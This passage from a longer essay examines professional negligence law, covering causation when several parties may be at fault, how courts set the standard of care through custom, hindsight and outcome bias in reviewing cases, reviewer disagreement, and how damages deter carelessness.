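Justice Richardson dissented because a company might have to pay for an injury it had probably played no part in. He was right about the individual case, but across many cases each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done, which is what Shavell's argument requires. Market share works here because all the companies made the drug to the same formula, so their pills carried the same risk. It would be a poor guide to which of several surgeons had made a mistake, because a surgeon with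 many patients may still be the most careful.

English courts faced a related problem with mesothelioma. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos dust in several jobs. The victims knew who had exposed them, but no one could establish scientifically which exposure had caused the disease. Under the but-for test, each employer could blame the others, so the Court of Appeal rejected all the claims, but the House of Lords allowed them.

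Parliament strengthened the rule in 2006. Anyone who negligently exposed the victim to enough asbestos to materially increase the risk is now liable for the entire damage. In *Sienkiewicz*, the employer had added only 18% to the asbestos Enid Costello breathed in from the general environment. If risk rises in proportion to the amount of dust, there was about a 15% chance that the employer's dust caused her cancer, but the UK Supreme Court still held the employer liable. A victim can therefore recover everything from one solvent employer, whereas under the California rule she loses the share of any company she cannot sue.

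A court needs neither approach if it can divide the harm. Asbestosis, another lung disease, gets worse with each exposure, so a judge can make each employer pay for part of it. Mesothelioma does not become more severe with a larger dose, so a judge cannot divide it this way.

### Work by many hands

Expert work often passes through a team, and a single harm may have several but-for causes. For instance, when a patient underwent a heart procedure meant for someone else, the nurse who sent the patient down and the person who designed the schedule could each have prevented the mix-up.

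The but-for test can also fail when there are two errors. Suppose a laboratory reports a cancer sample as healthy and the doctor never opens the report. A correct report would have changed nothing because the doctor would not have read it, and reading the incorrect report would not have helped, so neither error passes the test. Simons points out that courts already make an exception when each of several wrongs would have been enough to cause the harm.

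Courts can also pressure the people who know what happened. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient was injured while unconscious during surgery and could not say who was responsible. The California court inferred negligence and required the doctors and nurse to explain their conduct. This can produce an answer if somebody remembers or wrote something down. It could not do so in *Sindell*, because the manufacturers had never kept records of who took their pills.

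When a team uses software, the software's suppliers may also have contributed to an error. Suppose a hospital uses a program to flag suspicious X-rays, and a radiologist who relies on it misses a tumour. One company trained the underlying model, another built the program, and the hospital chose how sensitive it should be. To trace the error, an investigator needs a record of which version ran, which image and settings it received, what it reported, and what the radiologist saw and did afterwards. If any of this is missing, each party can blame another. Lawmakers can respond by letting courts presume causation, as EU law does in some cases.

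Good records could make software easier to investigate than a human decision. If the supplier has kept the exact version and the hospital has kept the image, an investigator can rerun the program with a new setting and see whether it flags the tumour. Nobody can do the same with a radiologist who has since learned of the cancer. But some programs give different answers to the same input, so a single run may mislead. If the program flags the tumour in 40 out of 100 runs with the new setting, the investigator has only a probability that the change would have helped. The investigator must still estimate whether the radiologist would have acted on the warning and whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient.

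## Fixing the standard: customary practice and its alternatives

Even when a patient can prove that different treatment would have prevented the harm, the court must still decide whether the doctor should have given it. In most negligence cases, the judge or jury decides by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Usual practice in the same trade is evidence but doesn't settle the matter.

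The standard example is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges along the US Atlantic coast when two of the barges sank in a storm. Weather broadcasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers, so the tugs' owner had done what most of its competitors did. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling" might have been too slow to adopt a new device.

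Professionals have usually faced an easier test, because their standard of care follows what competent colleagues ordinarily do. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, reports that US courts treated doctors like everyone else at the start of the twentieth century, and that doctors gained the privilege of setting their own standard as their social status rose.

Courts gave two reasons for this privilege. Jurors who cannot assess a treatment can at least decide, after hearing experts, whether other doctors use it. Courts also trusted doctors to put patients ahead of profit when settling on a practice. The Arizona Supreme Court cited this trust to explain why doctors, unlike car engineers, may set their own standard. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court even upheld a decision stating that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

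### Whose custom counts

US courts at first compared a doctor with colleagues in the same area. This protected country doctors who had little equipment, but it also meant that doctors in a town with poor care were held to a poor standard. Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, describe how the rule changed. States first made it easier for outsiders to testify, so that a New York doctor could tell a court what was usual in South Carolina. Later in the twentieth century, most states required the South Carolina doctor to practise as doctors did elsewhere in the country.

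Location can still matter where it limits what a doctor can do. Law professor Hall's *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026) notes that courts have overwhelmingly given up strictly local standards but still consider local circumstances. For example, a small clinic without a scanner would not be negligent merely because a city hospital would have scanned the patient.

A national standard gives no clear answer when the profession is divided. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes how English courts dealt with this in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctors had neither given him a relaxant drug nor held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible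 body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional HA*, the House of Lords confirmed that a judge cannot hold a doctor negligent just because the judge finds one respectable body of opinion more convincing than another.

US courts make a similar allowance for a "respectable minority" or for "two schools of thought", but they differ on how large the minority must be. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court required a "considerable number" of respected professionals in 1992, which leaves room for argument. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and lawyer whom Medical Economics interviewed for *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025), suggested that a practice might be legitimate if 20% of doctors follow it, provided the difference is reasonable. The allowance stops jurors from settling a scientific dispute that doctors have not settled. It also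 means a patient whose doctor chose the worse of two accepted treatments will usually lose, even if later research shows which was worse.

### When judges overrule the profession

The *Bolam* test seemed to protect any practice that enough doctors would defend. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997), the House of Lords added that the defence must also be logical. A doctor had failed to come to a small boy who was struggling to breathe, and the hospital argued that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. Experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that experts must have weighed the risks and benefits before a court could rely on their opinion, but he expected judges to reject a competent expert's view very rarely, and the boy's family lost. Berz notes that English courts have since used *Bolitho* against doctors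 who did not refer patients for an available diagnostic test when the harm was unlikely but serious.

The Washington Supreme Court went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). According to *Physicians and Surgeons*, a case note on the decision, Barbara Helling first saw her ophthalmologists in 1959 because she was short-sighted. Nine years later, when she was 32, they measured the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed much of her sight. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. The court held the doctors negligent even though they had followed this custom.

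Learned Hand had offered a way to reason about such cases in 1947. On his formula, someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If blindness is a loss of $1 million, a risk of one in 25,000 makes the test worth up to $40 per patient. A pressure test cost less than that, so the court's decision looks sensible.

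But the calculation assumes that the test finds every case and never raises a false alarm. Many people with raised eye pressure never develop glaucoma, and many people with glaucoma have normal pressure. Routine testing would have missed some patients and sent healthy people for further examinations, so the custom was easier to defend than the judges in *Helling v. Carey* realised. Justice Utter, in a concurring opinion, described the test as simple and harmless, with definitive results, but he was uneasy about blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the decision came close to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm whether or not they were careless.

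Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* in 1975 with a statute that tied the standard to the skill, care and learning of other members of the profession. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court held that *Helling* still applied, because the statute referred to the skill doctors possess and not to what they practise. Few other courts have followed *Helling*.

### The 2024 restatement

In May 2024, members of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. The institute's restatements summarise judge-made law and suggest improvements, and courts often follow them but don't have to.

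Section 5 requires doctors to provide the care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances". *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) lists the relevant circumstances, which include the patient's condition, the state of medical knowledge, the available resources and any differences in standards between groups of providers.

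This wording matters when doctors fall short of their own standards. Suppose 70% of surgeons skip a quick check before closing a wound, although nearly all of them would say a competent surgeon makes it. A surgeon who skips the check is not liable under a strict custom rule but can be liable under section 5. According to Peters, the official comments state that similarly deficient care by many other providers is no defence.

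Jurors still can't substitute their own view of good medicine for the profession's. The patient normally needs an expert to testify that other doctors would regard the care as incompetent, and Hall stresses that a jury may not second-guess a standard on which the profession agrees. Aaron told Medical Economics that it would remain very hard to hold a doctor liable for something every doctor does. So Section 5 probably would not have helped Barbara Helling, whose case the comments call anomalous.

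Peters recounts that an early version of the section gave custom more weight by presuming that it set the standard. Peters expected defence lawyers to object to the new section, but the strongest opposition came from the patients' side, perhaps because many states already used a less deferential test. The drafters removed the presumption in January 2024. The comments now say that prevailing practice is usually competent and often a useful benchmark.

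The restatement also allows courts to use clinical practice guidelines, in which medical bodies recommend how to treat a condition, but to give them more weight when they support the doctor than when they support the patient. Hall gives the example of a doctor who tells a woman at low risk of breast cancer that she doesn't need a mammogram every year, in line with a federal task force's recommendation of one every two years. Twenty months after her last scan, she learns that she has advanced cancer. If she sues, evidence that the doctor followed the task force's guideline is enough for a jury to find in the doctor's favour, even without a defence expert on the standard of care. If she relies on the American Cancer Society's advice to screen annually, she still needs an expert to say that the doctor was negligent.

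Two lawyers who represent patients, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, consider this unfair and point out that many guidelines are biased or poorly made. Hall replies that experts chosen by the parties have the same faults, and that the difference follows from what each side has to prove. A doctor needs to have met only one acceptable standard, but a patient must show that the doctor met none. This is a good argument as long as several approaches are acceptable. But the difference also means a new guideline protects doctors who adopt it more than it threatens those who ignore it. English judges are somewhat stricter with doctors. According to Berz, they expect a doctor who departs from national guidance to explain why.

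US law was already moving in this direction. Peters counted 21 states that had, by 2000, rejected reliance on custom or endorsed a "reasonable physician" test. Even where custom is the official standard, judges often let experts say that care was unacceptable without asking how common it was. In the JAMA article *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) nevertheless warn doctors that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice, and that states may adopt the restatement at different times and to different degrees. As of March 2025, Healthcare Perspectives Blog had found no reported decision that examined the restatement. The US Supreme Court has since cited it, but in a case about free speech (Hunter 2026, *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*).

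### What happened when states changed the standard

The move from local to national custom let economists test whether doctors respond to the legal standard. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, found that after a state adopted a national standard, the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30–50%. This suggests that doctors adjusted their practice, but a more typical treatment rate is not necessarily better for patients.

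Frakes and Jena (2016) therefore looked at the quality of care, using national hospital discharge records. In the 2015 draft, these records ran from 1977 to 2005, and about 16 states switched to a national standard during that time. Frakes and Jena compared how care changed in these states with how it changed in states that kept their rule. Switching to a national standard raised what the law required of doctors in states where care had been worse than average, and arguably lowered it where care had been better. They estimated these two effects separately, and also tested what happened when states capped damages for pain and suffering.

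The table shows the draft's simplest estimates. A minus sign means fewer deaths or complications, so better care.

| Measure | Standard raised | Standard lowered | Damages capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions, such as heart attacks | −7% | +5% | +1% |
| Hospital stays that good outpatient care could have prevented | −42% | −1% | −0.5% |
| Serious tears during childbirth | −33% | +5% | −8% |
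| Preventable complications of delivery | −33% | +12% | −5% |

The draft gives larger figures for some of these improvements, such as 54.5% for preventable hospital stays, because it treats logarithmic estimates as percentages. The pattern remains after correcting for this. Care improved markedly where the law required more of doctors. Most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance where it required less, and the rise in deaths there seems to have begun before the law changed. Damage caps had little effect. The largest estimated effect was a fall in injuries after a cap, whereas one would expect a rise if the threat of damages had been preventing them.

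Frakes and Jena compare the standard to a speed limit and damages to the fine. If the law requires doctors only to do what they already do, lower damages give them little reason to change. This is plausible, though doctors' insurance could also explain why caps on damages had so little effect.

States with poor care might have improved anyway, because unusually bad results tend to move back towards the average. The researchers looked for such a trend before the laws changed and found none. The results for deaths and childbirth tears are less secure, because they lose statistical significance once the analysis allows each state its own long-term trend. A more basic limitation is that these states only replaced local custom with national custom, so doctors had an existing practice to copy. The study is therefore good evidence that doctors respond to a higher standard, but weaker evidence about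 how they would respond to a standard that few doctors anywhere have met.

### Custom and new kinds of work

Custom works best when many people have done the same thing for a long time and have seen how it turned out. A common practice then reflects far more cases than one expert or judge could study, including problems that nobody wrote down. Because the practice existed before the patient was hurt, relying on it also gives some protection against hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known result was easier to predict than it was. Berz adds that custom makes decisions more predictable and shields defendants from a judge's prejudices. The mistake about the glaucoma test in *Helling* is another reason to be cautious about departing from custom.

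But doctors can repeat a practice for decades without learning whether it works. Peters cites radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer. Surgeons were so sure of its benefits that they held up clinical trials for decades, and thousands of women had an operation that turned out to be worthless. The surgeons had plenty of experience but had never properly compared their patients with similar patients who had smaller operations. Where results come late or nobody makes such comparisons, a widespread custom shows mainly that professionals agree.

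Even when the evidence is clear, doctors may take years to change their practice. Peters reports that 15 years after a major study showed the benefits of strict blood sugar control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Money can also shape what becomes customary. Doctors who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility order its services far more often than doctors who don't own one, which weakens the old argument that courts can trust the profession to put patients first.

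The rule may also discourage doctors from improving on custom. Suppose the usual treatment cures 70 patients in 100 and a new one cures 80. A doctor who switches to the new treatment will have 20 failures instead of 30, but in each of the 20 an expert can truthfully testify that most doctors would have done something else. With the usual treatment, the doctor would have had a good defence in all 30. University doctors have told Peters that they felt safer staying "in the pack" with discredited methods, though this evidence is anecdotal. The allowance for a respectable minority reduces the danger, but the first doctors to adopt a method may be too few to count as one.

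Some work has no customary practice. Patients often differ so much that no usual treatment exists for their combination of problems, and Hall mentions unprecedented crises for which the profession has no established standard. Even for common conditions, an expert who testifies about normal practice rarely knows what share of doctors follow it, and one doctor-lawyer has suggested that finding out would take a national survey. Without a known custom, experts can still say what they would have done, but they are then giving their own opinion.

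Berz discusses a current example, in which a hospital has a diagnostic AI system that outperforms the average doctor but gives no usable explanation of its results. Doctors have no long-standing practice for deciding when to overrule it. Berz argues that better average accuracy should not by itself oblige a doctor to use or follow the system, which may do worse for certain groups of patients. The duty should arise only once a competent institution has validated the system and the doctor has enough information to judge its output in the particular case. Courts would then examine how the hospital and the doctor decided to rely on the system, since they have no custom to apply. (Whether the developers of such systems have a custom of their own is a separate matter.)

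One alternative is to let jurors decide what was reasonable, as they do for tugboats. Peters argues that they would do so responsibly. In studies that compared verdicts with independent doctors' assessments, juries sided with the patient in only 10–20% of the cases the doctors considered weak and about half of those the doctors considered strong. Jurors therefore seem to favour doctors when in doubt. But these jurors had heard experts describe what other doctors do, so the studies don't show how well jurors would judge a treatment that no expert had relevant experience with.

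### The business judgment rule

Company directors often make decisions for which no custom exists, because no other company is in quite the same position. US courts mostly decline to judge whether such decisions were good. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder challenging the decision must first produce evidence against one of these points, for instance that a director stood to gain personally or that the board was grossly careless in gathering information. Without such evidence, the court upholds the decision unless no rational businessperson could have made it.

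The rule protects even directors who ignore what everyone else in their industry does. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued, claiming the baseball team lost money because it refused to install lights for night games, which every other major league team played. The team's president reportedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

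Directors can also be held liable for a decision that looks profitable. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union had agreed at a two-hour meeting to sell the company for well above its market price. The directors had heard a 20-minute presentation from the chief executive and seen no study of what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves before approving the price. The following year, Delaware changed its law to let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, and many companies did so.

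If a director has a conflict of interest, the court may examine the substance of the decision. In Delaware, directors who stand on both sides of a deal usually have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The court then has to estimate what the company or its assets were worth, which the rule normally allows it to avoid.

In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court explained why judges are reluctant to go further. Business decisions often have to be made quickly and with incomplete information, and a court cannot easily reconstruct the circumstances years later. Shareholders also benefit when directors take worthwhile risks, because they can invest in many companies and offset losses in some with gains in others. This last argument doesn't apply to medicine, because a patient can't offset a failed operation with other patients' successful ones.

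A judge can apply the rule without knowing what the right decision would have been, often from minutes, reports and evidence of the directors' financial interests alone. But directors know this, and a board can pay an investment bank for an opinion that a price is fair. The court can easily confirm that the directors obtained and read the opinion, but it may learn very little about whether the bank was right.

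## Judging the work once the result is known

Whichever standard applies, someone has to decide whether the expert met it, usually from the file alone. An expert witness or a member of a hospital panel reads the records in order and works out what the doctor knew at each point before judging the decision. Some panels use a form to guide the reading. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed British hospital reviews in which doctors worked through each part of the notes, then used their judgment to estimate how likely it was that the death had been preventable.

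Doctors write notes to treat the patient, so they rarely record the possibilities they considered and dismissed. Reviewers have to fill these gaps when they already know how the case ended.

### The effect of knowing the result

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true, though for most of these students it was false. Students given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those told the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff tested 24 reported endings, and each raised the estimate for that ending, by 10.8 percentage points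 on average.

This need not be a mistake, because people can learn something from a result about how likely it was. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the result. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read that the British won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats. An expert witness might similarly pick out the one abnormal test result in a long chart.

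Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. But other researchers have found the same bias in tasks much closer to what a court does.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for staff to tend a bridge through the winter in case of a flood. Only 24% of those who decided in advance thought it should (*When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 2023), but 57% of those who knew that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not having done so. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants and found that a harmful result made the harm seem more probable, which made people more likely to see negligence.

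Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment with a criminal case in which professional judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Earlier evidence about professional judges was sparse and inconsistent.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

People may also show outcome bias, rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly even if they know how likely that was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated this from hindsight bias by telling 20 students the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 if the operation succeeded and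 −0.05 if the man died, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) found the effect again with 692 participants.

Baron and Hershey accept some uses of outcomes. If a reviewer doesn't know what the doctor knew, a death is some evidence that the doctor ignored a warning, and that evidence matters more if the doctor has a reason to hide the facts. But the students already had all the relevant information, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the man's death.

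Doctors who review their colleagues show a similar bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Making a temporary injury permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making a permanent injury temporary raised it by 28 points.

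The anaesthetists worked from summaries, so some may reasonably have taken a permanent injury as a sign of a problem the summary left out. Even so, a shift of about 30 points is large, and it is worrying for malpractice suits because patients seldom sue over minor injuries.

### How often reviewers disagree

Reviewers who know the same outcome still often disagree with each other. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

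κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when errors are rare. In the Harvard study, the two teams that reviewed the same 318 records agreed about negligence in 297 of them (93%). But both teams found negligence so rarely that they would have agreed on about 91% by chance, which is why kappa was only 0.24.

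That result is fairly typical. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, reviewed 23 studies and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for reviewers' agreement on whether a death was preventable. Reviewers agree more easily about what happened than about whether anyone could have avoided it. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found good agreement on whether care had injured a patient but only fair agreement on whether the injury was preventable.

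Hayward and Hofer (2001) showed how much this matters for estimates of deaths from medical error. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. They rated 22.7% as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, similar to the rates in earlier studies. But when one doctor blamed an error for a death, most of the other reviewers of that death usually disagreed.

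Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later reanalysed these 383 reviews together with 644 from Britain. Only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the deaths. Some doctors were generally stricter than others, but most of the remaining variation was inconsistency from one review to the next.

Inconsistency among reviewers also makes preventable deaths look more common than the average reviewer thinks they are. Suppose the average reviewer would give a certain kind of death a 20% chance of having been preventable, but an occasional reviewer says 60%. If each death has only one reviewer, some of these deaths will count as "probably preventable", meaning above 50%. Mistakes in the other direction can't offset this, because few deaths belong above 50%. After correcting for inconsistency, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that the average reviewer would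 put fewer than 1% of the deaths above 50%.

Some of the other 99% may have been avoidable. In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) point out that if 100 patients who died each had a 20% chance of surviving with better care, about 20 of the deaths were avoidable, but a reviewer who applies a 50% threshold will count none. They recommend averaging the percentages instead. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that the percentages correspond to real probabilities and would rather ask reviewers how good the care was.

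### 1,452 malpractice claims

*Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* is among the most careful studies of whether malpractice litigation reaches the right result. It covered 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers, involving surgery, childbirth, missed diagnoses and medication. A doctor from a relevant specialty reviewed each file, which took 1.6 hours on average, and used a six-point scale like the Harvard study's to rate how strongly the evidence suggested that an error had caused the injury.

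| Reviewer's finding | Patient was paid | Patient was not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 653 | 236 |
| Injury without error | 145 | 370 |
| No injury | 6 | 31 |

The outcome matched the reviewer's finding in 73% of the claims in the table. In 16%, the patient received nothing despite an error, and in 10%, the patient received money for an injury that involved no error. The system therefore failed injured patients more often than it made doctors or their insurers pay without cause. Payments averaged $313,205 for claims without an error and $521,560 for claims with one.

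Trials were no more accurate than settlements. Patients won 39 of the 91 verdicts where the reviewer had found an error and 11 of the 117 where the reviewer had not. Overall, 70% of verdicts matched the reviewer's finding, compared with 73% of claims that ended out of court. The cases that went to trial may have been harder, but they cost insurers almost three times as much to defend.

Claims ended an average of five years after the injury, and a third took six years or more. For every dollar of compensation, the two sides spent 54 cents on lawyers, experts and other overhead. The researchers assumed that 35 of those cents went to the patients' lawyers and came out of the compensation. By that estimate, patients kept only a little more than half of what the insurers spent.

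The 73% figure depends on how reliable the reviewers were. They described 23% of the claims as close calls. When a second doctor reviewed about a tenth of the files, kappa for whether an error had occurred was 0.63, with a wide margin of uncertainty. It was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. If errors were as common in these files as in the whole sample, a kappa of 0.63 means two doctors would disagree about roughly one claim in six. Some of the apparent mistakes by insurers and courts may therefore have been mistakes by the reviewer.

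The payments also suggest that the system handles clear cases fairly well. Patients received money in 19% of claims with little or no evidence of error and in 84% of claims where an error was virtually certain. In close calls, they received money in 52% of claims where the reviewer leaned against an error and in 61% where the reviewer leaned towards one.

However, the reviewers knew how each claim had ended, because the researchers could not remove this information from the files. They told reviewers to ignore it, but Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome when he asked them to. A doctor who sees that an insurer paid half a million dollars may look harder for an error, so payment probably matched merit in fewer than 73% of claims. The second reviewers saw the same information, which may have raised their agreement with the first.

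### Adding reviewers

Hospitals can reduce random disagreement by averaging several independent ratings. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between cases. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability R:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single review has a reliability, r, of 0.4, three reviewers together have a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, and six have 2.4 / 3, or 0.8. Another six would raise it only to 0.89. The death reviews had a reliability of about 0.25, so a hospital would need 12 reviewers to reach 0.8 for a single death. If each took as long as the doctors in the malpractice study, the reviews would take 19 hours in total. In their 2019 review, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculated that if a single review had a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need between 8 and 17 reviews of one case before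 imposing sanctions.

Having two reviewers discuss each case did not make the ratings more reliable in an experiment with 13 doctors and the records of 95 patients. Discussion may lead a pair to agree with each other, but another pair can just as easily agree on the opposite.

The formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. When they all know that the patient died, they are likely to err in the same direction. Averaging does not remove this shared error, and it can make the ratings look better than they are. Suppose that 40% of the variation in single ratings reflects the quality of care, 20% comes from a bias that all reviewers share, and 40% is random. Because the shared bias makes reviewers agree, a single rating appears to have a reliability of 0.6, and the average of six appears to reach 0.9. But only 60% of the variation in that average reflects the quality of care, and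 adding reviewers could never raise that share above 67%.

Knowing the outcome is only one source of shared bias. A critic of Hayward and Hofer, writing for the anaesthesia safety foundation APSF (2001), suspected that many of their reviewers wanted to show that errors kill fewer patients than people say. This was speculation, but more reviewers with the same wish would not have helped. (AI reviewers may also share errors if they come from similar models.)

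Hospitals may also have their own habits of judgment. Ryder, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality*, found that peer review findings at US veterans' hospitals closely followed the same hospital's findings from the previous year but were unrelated to measures of its quality. Those measures have flaws, but the result suggests that some hospitals review more strictly than others. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues recommend distributing cases more or less at random among reviewers from across the health system. This would spread the effects of local habits across hospitals, but it would not remove a bias the whole profession shares.

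### Hiding the outcome and recording reasons

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to have little effect. Kamin and Rachlinski warned one group of mock jurors, whose judgments did not differ significantly from those of jurors who received no warning. *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (Conklin, 2022) quotes a study of lawsuits against auditors that described attempts to find effective remedies as "largely unsuccessful". An expert could instead tell jurors how likely the harm had been beforehand, but an expert who knows the outcome may overestimate that likelihood too.

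Hiding the outcome is more promising. A reviewer who reads the file only up to the moment of the decision cannot know what followed. But a request for review itself suggests that something went wrong, so the organiser also has to mix in cases that ended well. Hiding the outcome is fairly easy with X-rays but much harder with a hospital chart, because later notes often discuss earlier decisions, and someone has to cut the file without removing anything the doctor knew at the time.

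A court also can't hide the outcome from everyone, because it has to decide whether the error caused the injury. It could give that question to one expert and ask a second expert, who hasn't seen the outcome, about the standard of care. The second expert would miss some useful evidence, particularly if the doctor had left something out of the notes.

Experts can also write down their reasons when they make the decision. Later testimony is a poor substitute, even from an honest witness. Fischhoff describes a study in which, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated how likely various events were. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened.

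A note made at the time records what the expert believed. If a surgeon wrote that an operation carried an 8% risk of death, a reviewer can check that figure against what was known then, and will find it harder to imagine that the danger was obvious. But the note does not prevent outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's study knew the 8% figure and still rated the decision lower when the patient died.

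Some errors also involve no reasoning that could be recorded. A radiologist who overlooks a shadow, for example, has made no judgment about it to explain. Experts who expect a review may also write their notes to satisfy the reviewer, listing risks they never seriously considered, much as a company board can buy a favourable opinion to satisfy the business judgment rule.

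## Setting the penalty and measuring whether it changes behaviour

When a court decides that careless work caused the harm, it usually orders the defendant to compensate the victim for the loss. The payment can also make other professionals more careful, but only if they expect an error to cost them more than avoiding it would.

Suppose an engineer is designing a roof and can pay a colleague $20,000 to check the calculations. The check cuts the chance of a $1 million failure from 5% to 2%, so it prevents $30,000 of harm on average and is worth buying. Under strict liability, the engineer pays for any failure of the design, whether or not the engineer was careless, so the check reduces the engineer's expected damages by the same $30,000.

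Now suppose only 10% of failures lead to payment, because most owners never learn that the design was at fault or miss the deadline for suing. The check then saves the engineer only $3,000, and an engineer who thinks only about money will skip it. A court could restore the original incentive by multiplying damages by ten. Multiplying them by seven would be enough to persuade the engineer to do this check, but not an equally effective $25,000 check, even though that check would also be worth its price.

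Delay weakens the threat further. If the engineer pays 15 years later without interest, and money earns 5% a year, a $1 million award costs only about $481,000 in today's money. The multiplier then has to rise from 10 to about 21, which raises the award to about $21 million. But if the engineer has only $2 million, nobody can collect that much. The check can save the engineer at most $6,000, or about $2,900 after accounting for the delay, so no award would make the check worth buying.

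This calculation leaves out the engineer's conscience, reputation and licence, which may matter more than damages. It shows only how much the threat of damages adds to those incentives.

### Strict liability and negligence

A negligence rule gives the engineer a stronger reason to buy the check than strict liability does. If the court regards the check as sufficient care, an engineer who buys it owes nothing even if the roof fails, while one who skips it pays for every failure, or $50,000 on average. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) attributes the stronger incentive to this sudden drop in liability at the required level of care. Under strict liability, care only makes a payment less likely.

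The table shows how much the check saves the engineer in expected damages. The engineer buys it only if the figure is above $20,000.

| Situation | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure leads to payment | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| One failure in ten leads to payment | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| One in ten, paid 15 years later | $1,400 | $2,400 |
| One in ten, damages multiplied by ten | $30,000 | $50,000 |
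| One in ten, damages multiplied by ten, but assets of only $2 million | $6,000 | $10,000 |

Negligence can therefore still deter carelessness when more harm goes unpunished. Under it, the engineer buys the check if more than 40% of failures lead to payment, compared with 67% under strict liability.

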